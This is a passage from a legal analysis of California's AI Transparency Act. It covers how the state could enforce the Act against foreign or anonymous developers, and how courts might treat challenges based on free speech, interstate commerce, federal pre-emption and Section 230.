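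The law may also affect a small company even without a lawsuit. An investor, a buyer or a large customer can ask whether the company complies, and an unpaid liability of $5,000 a day could put them off.

### Reaching developers outside California

The Act covers developers abroad, but a California court can penalise one only if it has jurisdiction over that developer. A website that Californians can open may not be enough to establish jurisdiction. Paying customers or advertising in the state would strengthen the state's argument for it.

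A penalty is harder to collect from a provider with no property in California. Courts in other American states usually enforce California judgments, though penalties owed to a government can be harder to enforce. Foreign courts commonly refuse to collect another government's penalties. A developer in Seoul with no property in the United States could probably ignore the penalty, unless it hoped to do business in the United States later.

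Before the state can sue an anonymous developer, it has to identify them. It can demand records from American web hosts, domain registrars and payment companies, but these may lead only to a false name or a foreign company. From January 2027, the state may find it quicker to use the hosting rule, but that wouldn't help if the developer runs the model on their own server abroad.

People who publish under their own names and live in California are the easiest to reach. They are also more likely than an anonymous nudification site to have tried to comply.

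### Could a court block the Act?

There is no known legal challenge to the Act itself. The most likely arguments against it concern free speech, interstate commerce and federal power. Providers have to comply unless a court blocks the law, even if the arguments against it are promising.

#### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak or to silence them. The closest test is a case about another California law, AB 2013, which requires generative AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal court to stop the state from enforcing that law, citing the First Amendment and the constitutional protections for property and due process.

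In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use a model or rely on its output. A law regulating commercial speech generally must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. Bernal found that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning on this test but had not shown that it was likely to.

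xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported that the company asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse the ruling, and that the court had published no decision by 28 November. LawAI expects that the appeal may address how courts should evaluate such disclosure duties.

California has a good case for applying the same reasoning to marks on AI output. The marks contain plain facts about a file's origin, and preventing fraud is a stronger interest than satisfying consumers' curiosity. The marks are also invisible, so they don't interrupt anyone's message. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief by the institute, a free-speech organisation, supporting transparency laws for generative AI because such laws help users make informed decisions.

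A challenger would reply that the mark goes into individual pictures, including art and satire, not onto a company's web page. Deleting the user threshold strengthened this argument because the Act now covers hobbyists who give models away. Their speech is harder to call commercial, and courts review laws that compel noncommercial speech much more strictly. Requiring the provider's name in every picture could also expose a developer who publishes under a pseudonym, and the First Amendment protects anonymous speech. A court could excuse such developers and leave the Act in force for companies like Fernhill.

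Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reported that the Ninth Circuit recently let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked required reporting of indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. A provider's statement that its own system made a picture at 2:05 p.m. looks more like the disclosures the court allowed.

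A provider could also argue that the Act is too vague, since it leaves so much undefined. xAI complained that AB 2013 didn't make clear whether it covered systems that a company licenses or adapts from others, but Bernal would not decide the point because xAI hadn't shown that it had any such systems. The developer of an app built on another company's model would be better placed to make this argument against the Transparency Act, because that developer can't tell who is covered.

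#### Interstate commerce

States may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefits justify. The Act treats Californian and outside developers alike, which makes discrimination hard to show. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on pork from closely confined pigs, even though most of the affected farms were in other states.

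The best argument against the Act is that once Californians can use a system, its provider must mark every picture the system generates, including one that a Texan makes for another Texan. California could answer that providers are free to block Californians or offer them a separate version, and that many providers have to mark their output for Europe anyway. The state probably has the stronger argument, though a small developer who can't afford two versions would be a sympathetic plaintiff.

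#### Federal pre-emption

Congress can override, or "pre-empt", state law, but it has not passed a general law overriding state rules on AI. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed pre-empting such rules for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft would stop states from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

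Those words might not cover the Transparency Act, which mostly concerns what finished systems produce. But a publisher who has to train a watermark into an open-weight model could argue that the Act affects development.

Supporters of a single federal standard argue that developers can't follow a different set of rules in every state. This argument is strongest for small companies, which have the fewest lawyers. Opponents reply that states need to be able to act on new risks. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025) reports that Bonta joined a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general who made this case against an earlier proposal, citing risks to children in particular.

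The president has less power here than Congress because an executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law but can't repeal it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has contested every federal move towards pre-emption since December 2025. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, predicts that November's midterm elections won't end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard.

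Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 may already protect hosting platforms from the hosting rule. It generally prevents states from holding websites liable for publishing what their users upload. Hugging Face could argue that this covers models uploaded by users, which would make the hosting rule invalid. California might answer that the rule regulates a working product, not speech, and applies only when the host knows about the problem. The second point is weak because courts have often applied section 230 even to sites that knew about unlawful material. If the hosts won, AB 853's severability clause would let the court strike down the hosting rule and keep the rest of the bill.
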